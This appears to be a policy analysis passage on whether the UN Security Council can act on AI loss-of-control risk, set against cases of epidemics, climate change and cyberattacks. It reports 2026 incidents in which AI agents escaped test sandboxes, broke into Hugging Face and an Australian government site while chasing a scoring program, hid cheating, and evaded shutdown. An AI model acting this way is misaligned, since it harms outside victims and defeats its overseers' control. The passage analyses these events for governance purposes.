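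The Hugging Face break-in was one of several cases. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. In one, a malicious software package from a Claude model ran on 15 systems, as the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

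Australia's case is the closest to the Council's usual business because it involved a government. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. He was speaking to reporters in New York while the Council was meeting on AI, according to The Indian Express.

The known harm from these incidents consists of break-ins, exposed files, unwanted code on other people's machines and the work of cleaning up. None of the companies or governments involved has reported a death or an injury. (That is a statement about agents acting against their developers' intentions, and does not cover the use of AI for targeting in war.)

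### How the cases compare

The table gives the position when the Council voted or met, or, for Albania, when it wrote to the Council.

| Case | Deaths | Spread across borders | Speed | Visibility | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, July 2000 | 18.8 million | Worldwide | Slow: years between infection and death | Often hidden by stigma | Not needed |
| Ebola, September 2014 | 2,622 | Five West African countries | Cases doubled in about three and a half weeks | Overflowing clinics | Not needed |
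| COVID-19, July 2020 | 508,055 | Nearly every country | Cases grew by 1.6% a day | Daily national counts | Not needed |
| Georgia, March 2020 | None reported | Foreign attacker alleged | One attack, discussed over four months later | Little outside Georgia | Three Council members blamed Russia, which denied it |
| Albania, September 2022 | None reported | Foreign attacker alleged | One attack | Public diplomatic break | Albania blamed Iran, which denied it |
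| Lebanon, September 2024 | Civilian deaths and mass injuries | Foreign attacker alleged | Two days of explosions | Explosions in public | Lebanon blamed Israel |
| AI agents, September 2026 | None reported | At least one foreign government affected | Thousands of actions a day | Mostly known from logs and disclosures | Developers confirmed several cases |

The death toll from AI is similar to those in the Georgia and Albania cases and far below that in every health case, but AI incidents move faster than any of them. Ebola cases doubled about every three weeks, roughly the time between the three presidents' letter and the Council's resolution. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in days, too fast for the Council to intervene, and the Council met on loss of control about ten weeks later. If the Council has a useful role in such fast incidents, it is in preparing for them or dealing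 with disputes afterwards.

AI incidents are also harder to see than epidemics. Journalists, neighbours and health ministries can see an Ebola patient outside a full clinic. An AI agent that copies files leaves traces in logs, and the company that keeps them often has commercial reasons to say little about them. The public knows of the 2026 incidents mainly because victims noticed them or developers chose to disclose them, so there may well be others.

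Attribution has been easier for AI incidents than for cyberattacks so far. Russia and Iran denied the cyberattacks that others attributed to them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly admitted to incidents with their own models. AI incidents have therefore avoided one of the main obstacles to raising a cyberattack in the Council. But these admissions implicate companies, and the Council is used to disputes between states. Australia would have to show what the United States government did, or failed to do, before it could complain about more than a private firm's mistake. Attribution may also become harder, because it depends on developers keeping good records and being willing to admit incidents.

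### Is AI "too speculative"?

"Too speculative" can refer to two different claims about AI. One is that AI systems will not act against their developers' intentions and do damage outside the laboratory. But agents from two leading companies did both at least seven times in 2026, if the Australian case is counted, and independent investigators studied the largest incident. Loss of control is therefore no longer purely hypothetical.

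The other claim is that AI will not cause harm on the scale of an epidemic or a war. What happened in 2026 does not settle this, and the forecasts of worse events raise a separate problem for the Council. Yoshua Bengio combined the two claims when he told members that the dangers were "real and imminent". The break-ins are real, but whether a catastrophe is imminent is a matter of judgement, and several governments on the Council do not share Bengio's view.

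At that meeting, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and wanted the Council to help states share good practice instead of setting up global regulation. The United States objected to the Council's role and did not argue that the danger was imaginary, so it could raise the same objection even after much worse incidents.

Sceptics can also reply, with some justification, that these were contained test failures. Most of the known cases happened during tests, and in the OpenAI case the company was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it is not very surprising that they hacked. They seem to have been trying to beat a scoring program, not to harm Hugging Face. A company could reasonably respond with better sandboxes, which do not require a Security Council vote.

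The agents got out and broke into other people's systems, so "contained" is the wrong word. A failed experiment can still harm outsiders, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. One of the METR investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one before something worse. The investigator had direct access to the evidence, so the surprise is worth taking seriously, but the prediction is an opinion.

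A better argument against Council action on AI is that the victims coped. In 2014 the Council acted on Ebola when clinics were turning patients away and three presidents had asked for help. By contrast, Hugging Face fought off the agents itself with the help of AI. Its chief executive told the Council that it had used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. The defence worked, but it depended on which tools happened to be available. A hospital network or a small state's tax office might not manage as well.

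Until an AI incident overwhelms a government, the 2026 record supports a modest request for an investigation under Article 34 much better than a finding under Article 39. A government that discovers a foreign company's AI agent in its files has a plausible case for an investigation, and Australia could make that case without showing that anyone had died.

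## Can the Council act on a danger that has not yet happened?

An investigation into the Australian case would look back at one event, but most warnings about AI concern events that have not happened. Nothing in the Charter stops the Council from acting on warnings. Article 1 lists "the prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the UN's purposes, and Article 39 lets the Council act on a threat without waiting for a breach. The Charter does not define how likely, how near or how well documented a danger has to be.

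### The case for acting early

The Council has already acted on dangers that lay partly in the future. The conditional phrase "if unchecked" in resolution 1308 let members agree on a link between AIDS and security without showing that AIDS had started a war. Only the epidemic's effect on stability was in doubt, not its existence.

In December 1992, with war under way elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia, the Council sent peacekeepers to Macedonia, which was still at peace and whose president had asked for them. They stayed until 1999, when China vetoed an extension about a month after Macedonia recognised Taiwan. Macedonia had no war while the troops were there, but nobody can prove that they prevented one. It would be just as hard to prove that a preventive measure on AI had worked.

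The fullest argument for acting early comes from *A More Secure World* (2004), a report by a panel of 16 senior figures whom Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed after the invasion of Iraq. The panel distinguished pre-emptive force, used against an imminent attack, from preventive force, used against a real but non-imminent danger. It argued that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack but must take its evidence of a more distant danger to the Security Council. It thought Chapter VII was broad enough for the Council to authorise even preventive force, and it wanted the Council to act earlier than it had in the past.

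The panel was thinking mainly of hostile states and of terrorists with nuclear weapons, but part of its reasoning applies to AI. If the Council may authorise force against a danger that is not imminent, it may surely order milder measures, such as the reporting of serious incidents. In 2004 it took a measure short of force when it ordered states, in resolution 1540, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, though no terrorist group had set off a nuclear weapon.

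Security Council Report made a more practical argument for acting early in its March 2026 study, warning that the effects of new technologies may become fully visible only after companies have deployed them at scale, when the risks are harder to contain. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot told the Council in September that governments must regulate AI as they had regulated the atom (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). That comparison gives limited support for acting early, because the General Assembly set up its atomic energy commission in January 1946, more than five months after Hiroshima.

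### How far could the idea of a threat stretch?

If a danger counts as a threat because it might one day contribute to violence, the Council could act on almost anything, including food prices, migration and unemployment. Council decisions bind every member state and courts seldom review them, so fifteen governments could regulate almost any area of policy by predicting that it will lead to violence.

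Forecasts can also be wrong. In February 2003 US secretary of state Colin Powell presented intelligence to the Council on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Council did not authorise the invasion that followed, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. The episode shows how confidently a government can present a mistaken forecast, though supporters of the 2004 panel can say it also shows why such evidence should go before a sceptical Council.

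The usual reply is that the Council is limited enough because a resolution needs nine votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. This reassures the permanent members and their allies, but the other 188 UN members have no veto. The 2004 panel proposed that the Council also weigh the seriousness of the threat, the real purpose of the action, the alternatives, proportionality, and whether acting would do more harm than not acting. Governments did not adopt these tests at the 2005 World Summit, where they merely reaffirmed that the Charter was sufficient to deal with the full range of threats.

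A better answer is to require advocates to explain how a technology could lead to conflict. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France did this in September 2026 when it argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to get. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* described another possibility, in which interacting algorithms "trigger a war". Both claims are about peace between states, so members can question them in a way they cannot question a general warning about humanity's future.

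Describing a route would not satisfy everyone. According to 尚 and 谭, Russia's deputy ambassador told the same meeting that states should decide on AI controls nationally, and that any dialogue must be between governments and based on consensus. Better evidence would not remove this objection, because it is to international rules as such.

### Whether, when and by what path

Calling a danger uncertain can mean that it might never happen, or that nobody knows when or how it would happen. Climate change and loss of control over AI differ on all three points.

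| Uncertainty | Climate change as a cause of conflict | Catastrophic loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Scientists have measured the warming; its effect on conflict seems modest and is in dispute | Experts' estimates run from almost nil to likely |
| When | Gradually, over decades | Within a few years, much later or never; possibly abrupt |
| By what path | Indirect, through harvests, incomes and weak governments | Several proposed routes, none agreed |

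Uncertainty about whether a danger will occur is a reason to collect evidence, while uncertainty about when it will occur is a reason to make arrangements in advance, especially if the event could be abrupt. Not knowing how the harm would happen makes it hard to choose any measure, because a rule against AI-designed pathogens, for example, would do nothing about AI agents that break out of a test.

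The Council has time to learn about a danger that develops gradually, but each year's members can also leave the matter to the next year's. If the danger comes abruptly, better evidence may not arrive in time for the Council to act.

### Does climate change cause armed conflict?

The physical science of warming is among the best-documented evidence the Council has ever had before it. The evidence that warming leads to war is much weaker. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, pooled 60 earlier studies and estimated that a one-standard-deviation shift towards heat or extreme rainfall raises the frequency of conflict between groups by 14%. Buhaug and colleagues (2014) replied in *One effect to rule them all?* that the paper had combined studies that were not comparable, and that the literature did not support such a general effect.

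In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach and colleagues (2019) tried to establish what the field could agree on. They used expert elicitation, questioning 11 specialists in depth and asking them to put numbers on their judgements. The specialists came from several disciplines and had publicly disagreed with each other. Their best estimates of the share of armed conflict risk influenced by climate over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%, and every specialist's range included 10%.

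They all ranked other causes well above climate, including poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They were also less certain about climate than about any other cause. They put the chance of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C.

Eleven people is a small sample and these are judgements, not measurements, but the eleven had good reason to challenge one another, so their range is probably the best single summary available. It is consistent with how the Council has handled climate change. A factor that worsens conflicts with other causes fits easily in a resolution on Lake Chad, but is harder to present as a threat in itself. Decades of excellent measurements of warming have not changed this, because the Council's responsibility is armed conflict.

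### What the Council heard on 23 September 2026

Bengio, Amodei and Altman gave the Council a different kind of warning, about an event with no historical record to measure. Of the three, Bengio relied most on past events. According to Stanciuc, he told members that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He said companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions".

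He named three threats (catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control) and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He worried that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons and that capabilities might grow faster than developers can control them. He called this "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. His requests were fairly modest: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, ways to verify what models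 can do, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke most directly about speed. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he said, warning that it might move too fast for people to follow or intervene, as quoted in indy100's *Sam Altman warns about the potential dangers of AI*. He told members that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. But he also warned against "doomerism" and promised a "middle path", according to The Journal's *We will slow down as much as necessary*.

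Neither Borenstein and Peltz nor Arab News reports that any of the three gave a probability or a date at the meeting. Bengio had been more explicit about uncertainty in September 2025, when he told the Council that nobody knew how fast AI would advance, but that some systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years. He wanted governments to plan for loss of control even if its "probability is small", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). By 2026 he was calling the dangers "real and imminent".

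Ed Miliband, the UK foreign secretary, told the Council that when company executives warn about their own products, "we cannot ignore them. Because they are right" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A warning that goes against the speaker's commercial interest is usually more credible than a boast. But a company also gains if customers and investors believe its product is immensely powerful, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt. The independent findings on the Hugging Face attack give the Council a sounder basis for acting than either executive's opinion.

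### How far the experts disagree

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and about 100 experts contributed to its 2026 edition. The report uses "loss of control" for cases in which nobody has a clear way to regain control. This is a stricter test than whether someone can readily stop a system, and it would exclude the July incident, because OpenAI contained its agents. The report found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is in this stricter sense, and that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but not enough to cause it.

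The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was published in February 2026, before that summer's incidents. It warned that safety testing was getting harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, according to Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio*. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, and those that wait for proof may act too late.

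Surveys measure the disagreement, but not very well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. The median researcher put a 5% probability on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A separate group answered the same question with humans' inability to control AI specified as the cause, and their median was 10%. These estimates are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. The answers show little more than that researchers take the danger seriously.

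Expectations about timing can change quickly. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate from a survey one year before.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups had incentives to persuade each other but hardly converged. These forecasts predate the 2026 incidents, and some respondents would presumably answer differently now.

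Prominent sceptics mainly reject the premise that advanced AI poses such a danger. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lack basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time for ordinary tools such as audits and monitoring. They would rather governments make societies resilient to accidents than restrict who may build AI.

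The Hugging Face attack is evidence against the view that agents would not evade their controls. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who can point out that a company noticed the attack and repelled it. No existing evidence can settle whether much more capable systems would be as easy to stop.

### Same probability, opposite votes

Even if the members agreed on a probability, they could still vote differently. As a simple rule, a government backs a measure if Δp × H > C, where Δp is the reduction in risk, H is the harm to its own country, and C is the measure's cost to it.

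All the numbers below are invented. The measure is a binding duty on states to make AI developers report incidents and accept outside inspection. Both governments believe it would cut the ten-year risk of a serious loss of control from 2% to 1.5%, so Δp is 0.005.

| Invented figures | State that hosts developers | State that hosts none |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens (H) | $4,000 billion | $400 billion |
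| Expected benefit (0.005 × H) | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost of the measure (C) | $50 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Vote | Against | For |

The host has ten times as much to lose from the disaster but still votes no, because it bears nearly all the burden of slower product launches, lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead over a rival.

The probability matters little to how the two states vote. If the measure removes a quarter of the risk, the host supports it only when the initial risk is above 5%, while the other state supports it whenever the risk is above 0.1%. Between those figures, they vote on opposite sides. Even a major scientific finding that raised the estimate from 1% to 4% would not change either vote.

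Other assumptions would change the votes. If the harm to the whole world were $20,000 billion and the host counted all of it, the expected benefit would be $100 billion and the host would vote yes. If the host counted only its own share, the rest of the world, which would gain $80 billion, could in principle cover the host's $30 billion shortfall through trade or other concessions. If the state without developers feared losing access to foreign AI tools, at a cost of $3 billion, it would vote no.

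Governments do not make this calculation, though US president Donald Trump came close to stating a value for C the day before the Council met. He told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as Arab News reported. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument has merit, particularly for the largest harms. If a government entered human extinction as H, almost any measure would pass at almost any probability, which would revive the objection about the Council's unlimited reach. The rule is most useful for harms that people can roughly estimate, and for measures that governments can reverse if the estimate proves wrong.

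### Why the promise on science produced no regular reports

Regular reports would help with all this by showing members whether the danger was growing. The October 2024 statement on science led to none, and the simplest explanation is that the Council made a commitment to itself but asked nobody to report. The Council gets regular information when it requests it, as with the Secretary-General's reports on the protection of civilians. Even the 2011 statement on climate change asked for information in the Secretary-General's reports.

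The format made a stronger text difficult, since any one of the fifteen members could have blocked a reporting clause. Qualifications such as "where appropriate" left later Councils free to decide that the time was not right.

The statement also lost its sponsor ten weeks after the Council adopted it, when Switzerland's two-year term ended on 31 December 2024. No rule obliged another member to take over.

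The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", Xinhua reported. But the Council has no systematic way to draw on such bodies, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which doubts that the permanent members agree enough to create a dedicated body of their own.

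Latvia and Greece have taken a smaller step by setting up an informal expert group on emerging threats, which was due to hold its first session in November 2026. When Latvia's ambassador announced the group, she said the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and left that task to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The group could give members the regular scientific briefings that the 2024 statement did not provide, if a member keeps convening it.

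## Does an authoritative scientific assessment make the Council act?

Regular briefings would keep members informed, but the Council has often had good information and done little with it. The three older subjects differ in who provides that information. An international organisation can formally declare a health emergency, and governments jointly approve summaries of climate science, but no international body has the job of saying what happened in a cyber incident. AI now has two international scientific assessments, and both look much more like the climate arrangement than the health one.

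### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's authority comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Their central term is a "public health emergency of international concern". *PHEIC*, a glossary entry from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, defines it as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The procedure has five steps.

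1. A government that finds an unusual outbreak asks four questions. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, it must notify WHO within 24 hours.

2. The notice goes through a national contact point that has to be reachable at all hours, as Dolea (2023), who heads WHO's secretariat for the regulations, explains. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers, and ask the government to verify them.

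3. WHO's director-general convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts and invites the affected state to present its views.

4. The committee advises, and the director-general decides.

5. Once there is a declaration, and only then, the director-general may issue temporary recommendations, according to ASIL Insights (2024), a series from the American Society of International Law. States do not have to follow them. The committee meets again every three months to review the emergency and the advice, according to WHO's *IHR Emergency Committee*.

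WHO can declare a health emergency even when its experts disagree, because the director-general alone makes the decision. In July 2022 the director-general declared one over the mpox outbreak, although nine committee members advised against it and six were in favour.

### From declaration to resolution

| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| WHO first reports or learns of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
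| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Council adopts a resolution | 18 September 2014 | 1 July 2020 |
| Days from first notice to declaration | 138 | 30 |
| Days from declaration to resolution | 41 | 153 |
| Total days | 179 | 183 |

WHO was slow to declare the Ebola outbreak an emergency, and an independent panel that it commissioned later called the delay unjustifiable. Once WHO had made the declaration, the Council acted in less than six weeks. For COVID-19, WHO's Emergency Committee reconvened after a week's pause and unanimously advised declaring an emergency (Villarreal, 2022). The Council took another five months to act, mainly because the United States and China disagreed over whether its resolution should mention WHO.

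The two totals are almost equal, probably by coincidence. But WHO's much faster declaration on COVID-19 did not lead to a faster Council resolution.

The Council also used WHO's work differently in the two cases. In resolution 2177, on Ebola, it urged states to carry out WHO's temporary recommendations, and its call to lift general travel restrictions closely followed WHO's advice against general travel bans. WHO had also established that COVID-19 was an emergency, but the Council's main demand in resolution 2532 was a ceasefire, an idea that came from Secretary-General Guterres's appeal in March 2020 rather than from WHO.

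The Council can also act on a disease before WHO declares an emergency. On 17 October 2018, WHO's Emergency Committee advised that the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo was not yet an emergency. The Council adopted resolution 2439 thirteen days later, and WHO declared the emergency in July 2019. The Council was concerned about the armed groups in the area, and its authority to address them doesn't depend on WHO's assessment of the disease.

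By the end of 2024 WHO had declared eight emergencies, including swine flu, Zika and mpox. Only the declarations on West African Ebola and COVID-19 led to a Council resolution devoted to the disease. A declaration therefore makes it easier for the Council to act, but has usually not been enough.

### What climate science gave the Council

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) through two UN agencies in 1988. It assesses published research rather than doing its own, and produces a major set of reports every six or seven years. Government representatives then approve each summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This is slow, but it makes it hard for governments to dispute the text later.

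The IPCC has no formal role at the Council, so others have mostly presented its findings there. The United Kingdom held the first climate debate in April 2007, eleven days after the IPCC released a report on the effects of warming. Achim Steiner, head of the UN Environment Programme, briefed members in 2011. In January 2019 Pavel Kabat, chief scientist of the World Meteorological Organization, gave that agency's first briefing to the Council.

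In August 2021 the IPCC reported that humans had unequivocally warmed the climate. Its member governments, which include Russia, India and China, had approved the wording. Four months later none of the three voted for the draft resolution on climate and security.

Opponents of Council action on climate change did not need to contradict the IPCC, because they mainly argued that the subject belonged in other UN bodies. Russia added that treating climate change as a security threat would distract the Council from the real causes of conflict.

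The IPCC's findings gave Russia some support on that point. In February 2022 the panel concluded that factors other than climate were the main drivers of existing conflicts within states, and that the statistical association between extreme weather and these conflicts was weak.

Climate science has had much more influence outside the Council. Governments had IPCC reports to draw on when they negotiated the 1992 climate convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Scientific assessment seems to work best in a body whose members already agree that the subject belongs there.

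### Cyber attacks and rival accounts

Cyber operations have no equivalent of WHO or the IPCC. Governments attribute attacks using their own intelligence, often with help from private companies. Microsoft, for instance, investigated the 2022 attack on Albania at the government's request and also blamed Iran. In 2017 the company proposed an independent international organisation to attribute attacks by states, but governments did not create one.

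Such an organisation would settle only part of the dispute. Security Council Report explains that to hold a state responsible, an accuser must identify the hackers and also connect the state to them, for example by showing that it controlled or funded them, or at least knowingly tolerated what they did. Council members can therefore accept the technical findings and still disagree about whom to blame.

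### The two assessments of AI

Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, requested the older of the two, the *International AI Safety Report*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts writing the report had full discretion over its content. They do not make specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The 2026 edition was meant to inform an AI summit held in India the month it was published, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026).

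The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Secretary-General recommends the panel's 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them to serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

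The panel's job is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The United States requested a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members on 12 February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Newsday reported that Russia, China and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions.

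The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN to focus on its core missions, listing international peace and security first. She presumably did not mean that the Security Council should take up AI instead, but a member that wants the Council to do so could quote her in support.

The resolution confines the panel to the "non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). In the second revision, "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had promised the panel. In the third revision it covered the new resolution, and by 17 July it covered everything the panel does.

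The General Assembly's separate resolution on military AI in turn excludes the civilian domain. That division suits the Assembly but not the Council, which has to deal with wars. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many speakers at the September 2025 debate wanted formal controls on military AI. Pakistan's defence minister told members that its conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. The panel's mandate does not allow it to assess that claim.

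The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions so that people could not shut them down.

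Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel judged the extent of that risk poorly understood. It also noted that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share.

Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel only included findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes its warning about control harder to dismiss than Bengio's personal view. But the panel could not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents set up their message board six days after the panel published. Its next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

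The panel has no formal link to the Security Council. Resolution 79/325 does not mention the Council, and the panel has no duty to report to it. But the resolution does not forbid a briefing, and the Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information. Bengio had already briefed members in 2025, before the General Assembly appointed anyone to the panel, so his invitation in 2026 may have been due more to his reputation than to his role as co-chair.

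A more formal route is Article 99 of the Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace. He could rely on the panel's findings to do so. In November, however, Guterres cited the panel to the Council only in support of wider cooperation.

### Four conditions

The WHO declaration on Ebola was useful to the Council for four reasons. It had a legal trigger, so members knew that an authorised official had made a formal decision. It concerned a named event, identified the places affected, and came with advice that states could carry out, such as screening travellers at airports. The table applies these conditions to each assessor.

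| Assessor | Legal trigger | Named event | Place | Advice states could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes, though COVID-19 soon reached nearly everywhere | Yes |
| IPCC | No | No | Regions, not particular crises | Policy options only |
| States and companies on cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes, but the accused state usually denies it | Mostly technical fixes |
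| International AI Safety Report | No | Only as examples | No | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Only as examples so far | No | No |

The UN panel could meet the second condition without a new mandate. It can issue thematic briefs on its own initiative, so it could publish one on a particular incident if developers gave it enough evidence. The brief could also name the countries affected. Giving advice would be harder, because the General Assembly told the panel not to be prescriptive.

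Where Ebola broke out mattered partly because the Council was already dealing with Liberia. When COVID-19 spread almost everywhere, members focused on the conflicts already on their agenda. A general warning about frontier AI is even harder to connect to a specific country or conflict.

### Does assessment turn a danger into a security issue?

Securitization theory gives some reason to think that an authoritative scientific assessment makes the Council act. People are more likely to accept that something is a threat when a speaker they trust says it, and few speakers are more trusted than a scientific body that governments have set up. The Ebola case fits this well, since WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, addressed the Council on the day it voted, and members asked states to follow WHO's advice.

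But the climate case is strong evidence against the idea that an authoritative assessment makes the Council act. The governments that opposed the draft resolution had approved the IPCC's reports, which drew on decades of work. A good assessment makes it harder to deny that a danger exists, but it does little to persuade a government that accepts the danger and says the Council is the wrong place to deal with it. The United States already takes that position on AI, so another warning from the AI panel is unlikely to change its vote.

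Governments approve the IPCC's text but not the UN panel's, so no government has to stand by what the panel writes. This lets the panel work faster and write more freely, but a hostile government can disown the result.

Some people would prefer to keep the panel away from the Council altogether, because the link might politicise the panel's work. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between science and politics a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He warns that institutions lose authority when they fail to keep that balance. Ukraine's objection to the panel's Russian member suggests that political disputes over the panel have already begun.

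The Council's response to chemical attacks in Syria illustrates this worry. In 2015 it set up a team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify who was responsible. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, two days before the investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. After more vetoes in November, the mandate expired.

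That is a strong argument against making the AI panel a Council body, since any permanent member could then end it by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. It is a much weaker argument against inviting the co-chairs to speak, because the panel would still depend on the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, for its existence and its members. Regular briefings might lead scientists to soften their findings to please powerful governments, but that risk already exists in the Assembly.

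### What an emergency trigger for AI would need

An AI version of WHO's procedure would first have to define a reportable incident. WHO's four questions adapt fairly well: whether the harm is serious, whether the behaviour is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it might lead other states to retaliate or restrict trade. The Australian case would probably qualify on the second and third questions even though nobody was hurt.

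Someone must then have a duty to report. In health, governments have that duty, but an AI developer will often know about an incident first, so national laws would have to require companies to tell their governments. Parts of such a system already exist. The preliminary report notes that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and that the EU will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. None of these arrangements gives anyone the power to declare an international emergency.

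A single official would have to make that declaration, after hearing from a small committee of experts. The 40-member panel would be badly suited to this because it reports only what its members broadly agree on, and an emergency usually begins before they agree. The official would also need access to developers' logs, or the declaration would rest on whatever the developers chose to disclose.

The advice would have to be specific enough for a government to follow. It could include having stolen passwords cancelled, getting a malicious software package removed, or making sure developers keep their records. In a serious case, the host government might be advised to keep a particular model off the internet until its developer has found the fault. Like WHO's recommendations, such advice could be non-binding and lapse after a few months, which would limit the harm from a false alarm.

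A trigger like this would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which was over before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Under a 24-hour rule, other governments would have known by 21 July and could have asked their own developers to look for similar escapes. The delay was longer in the Australian case, with about three months between the intrusion and the prime minister's public statement.

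No existing organisation has the authority to run such a system. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its session beginning in September 2027, which would be a natural time to add a faster procedure. Arab News reported that the United States and China have discussed their own notification system for AI incidents that affect national security. That might well be quicker to set up, but the other thirteen Council members would depend on what the two governments chose to pass on.

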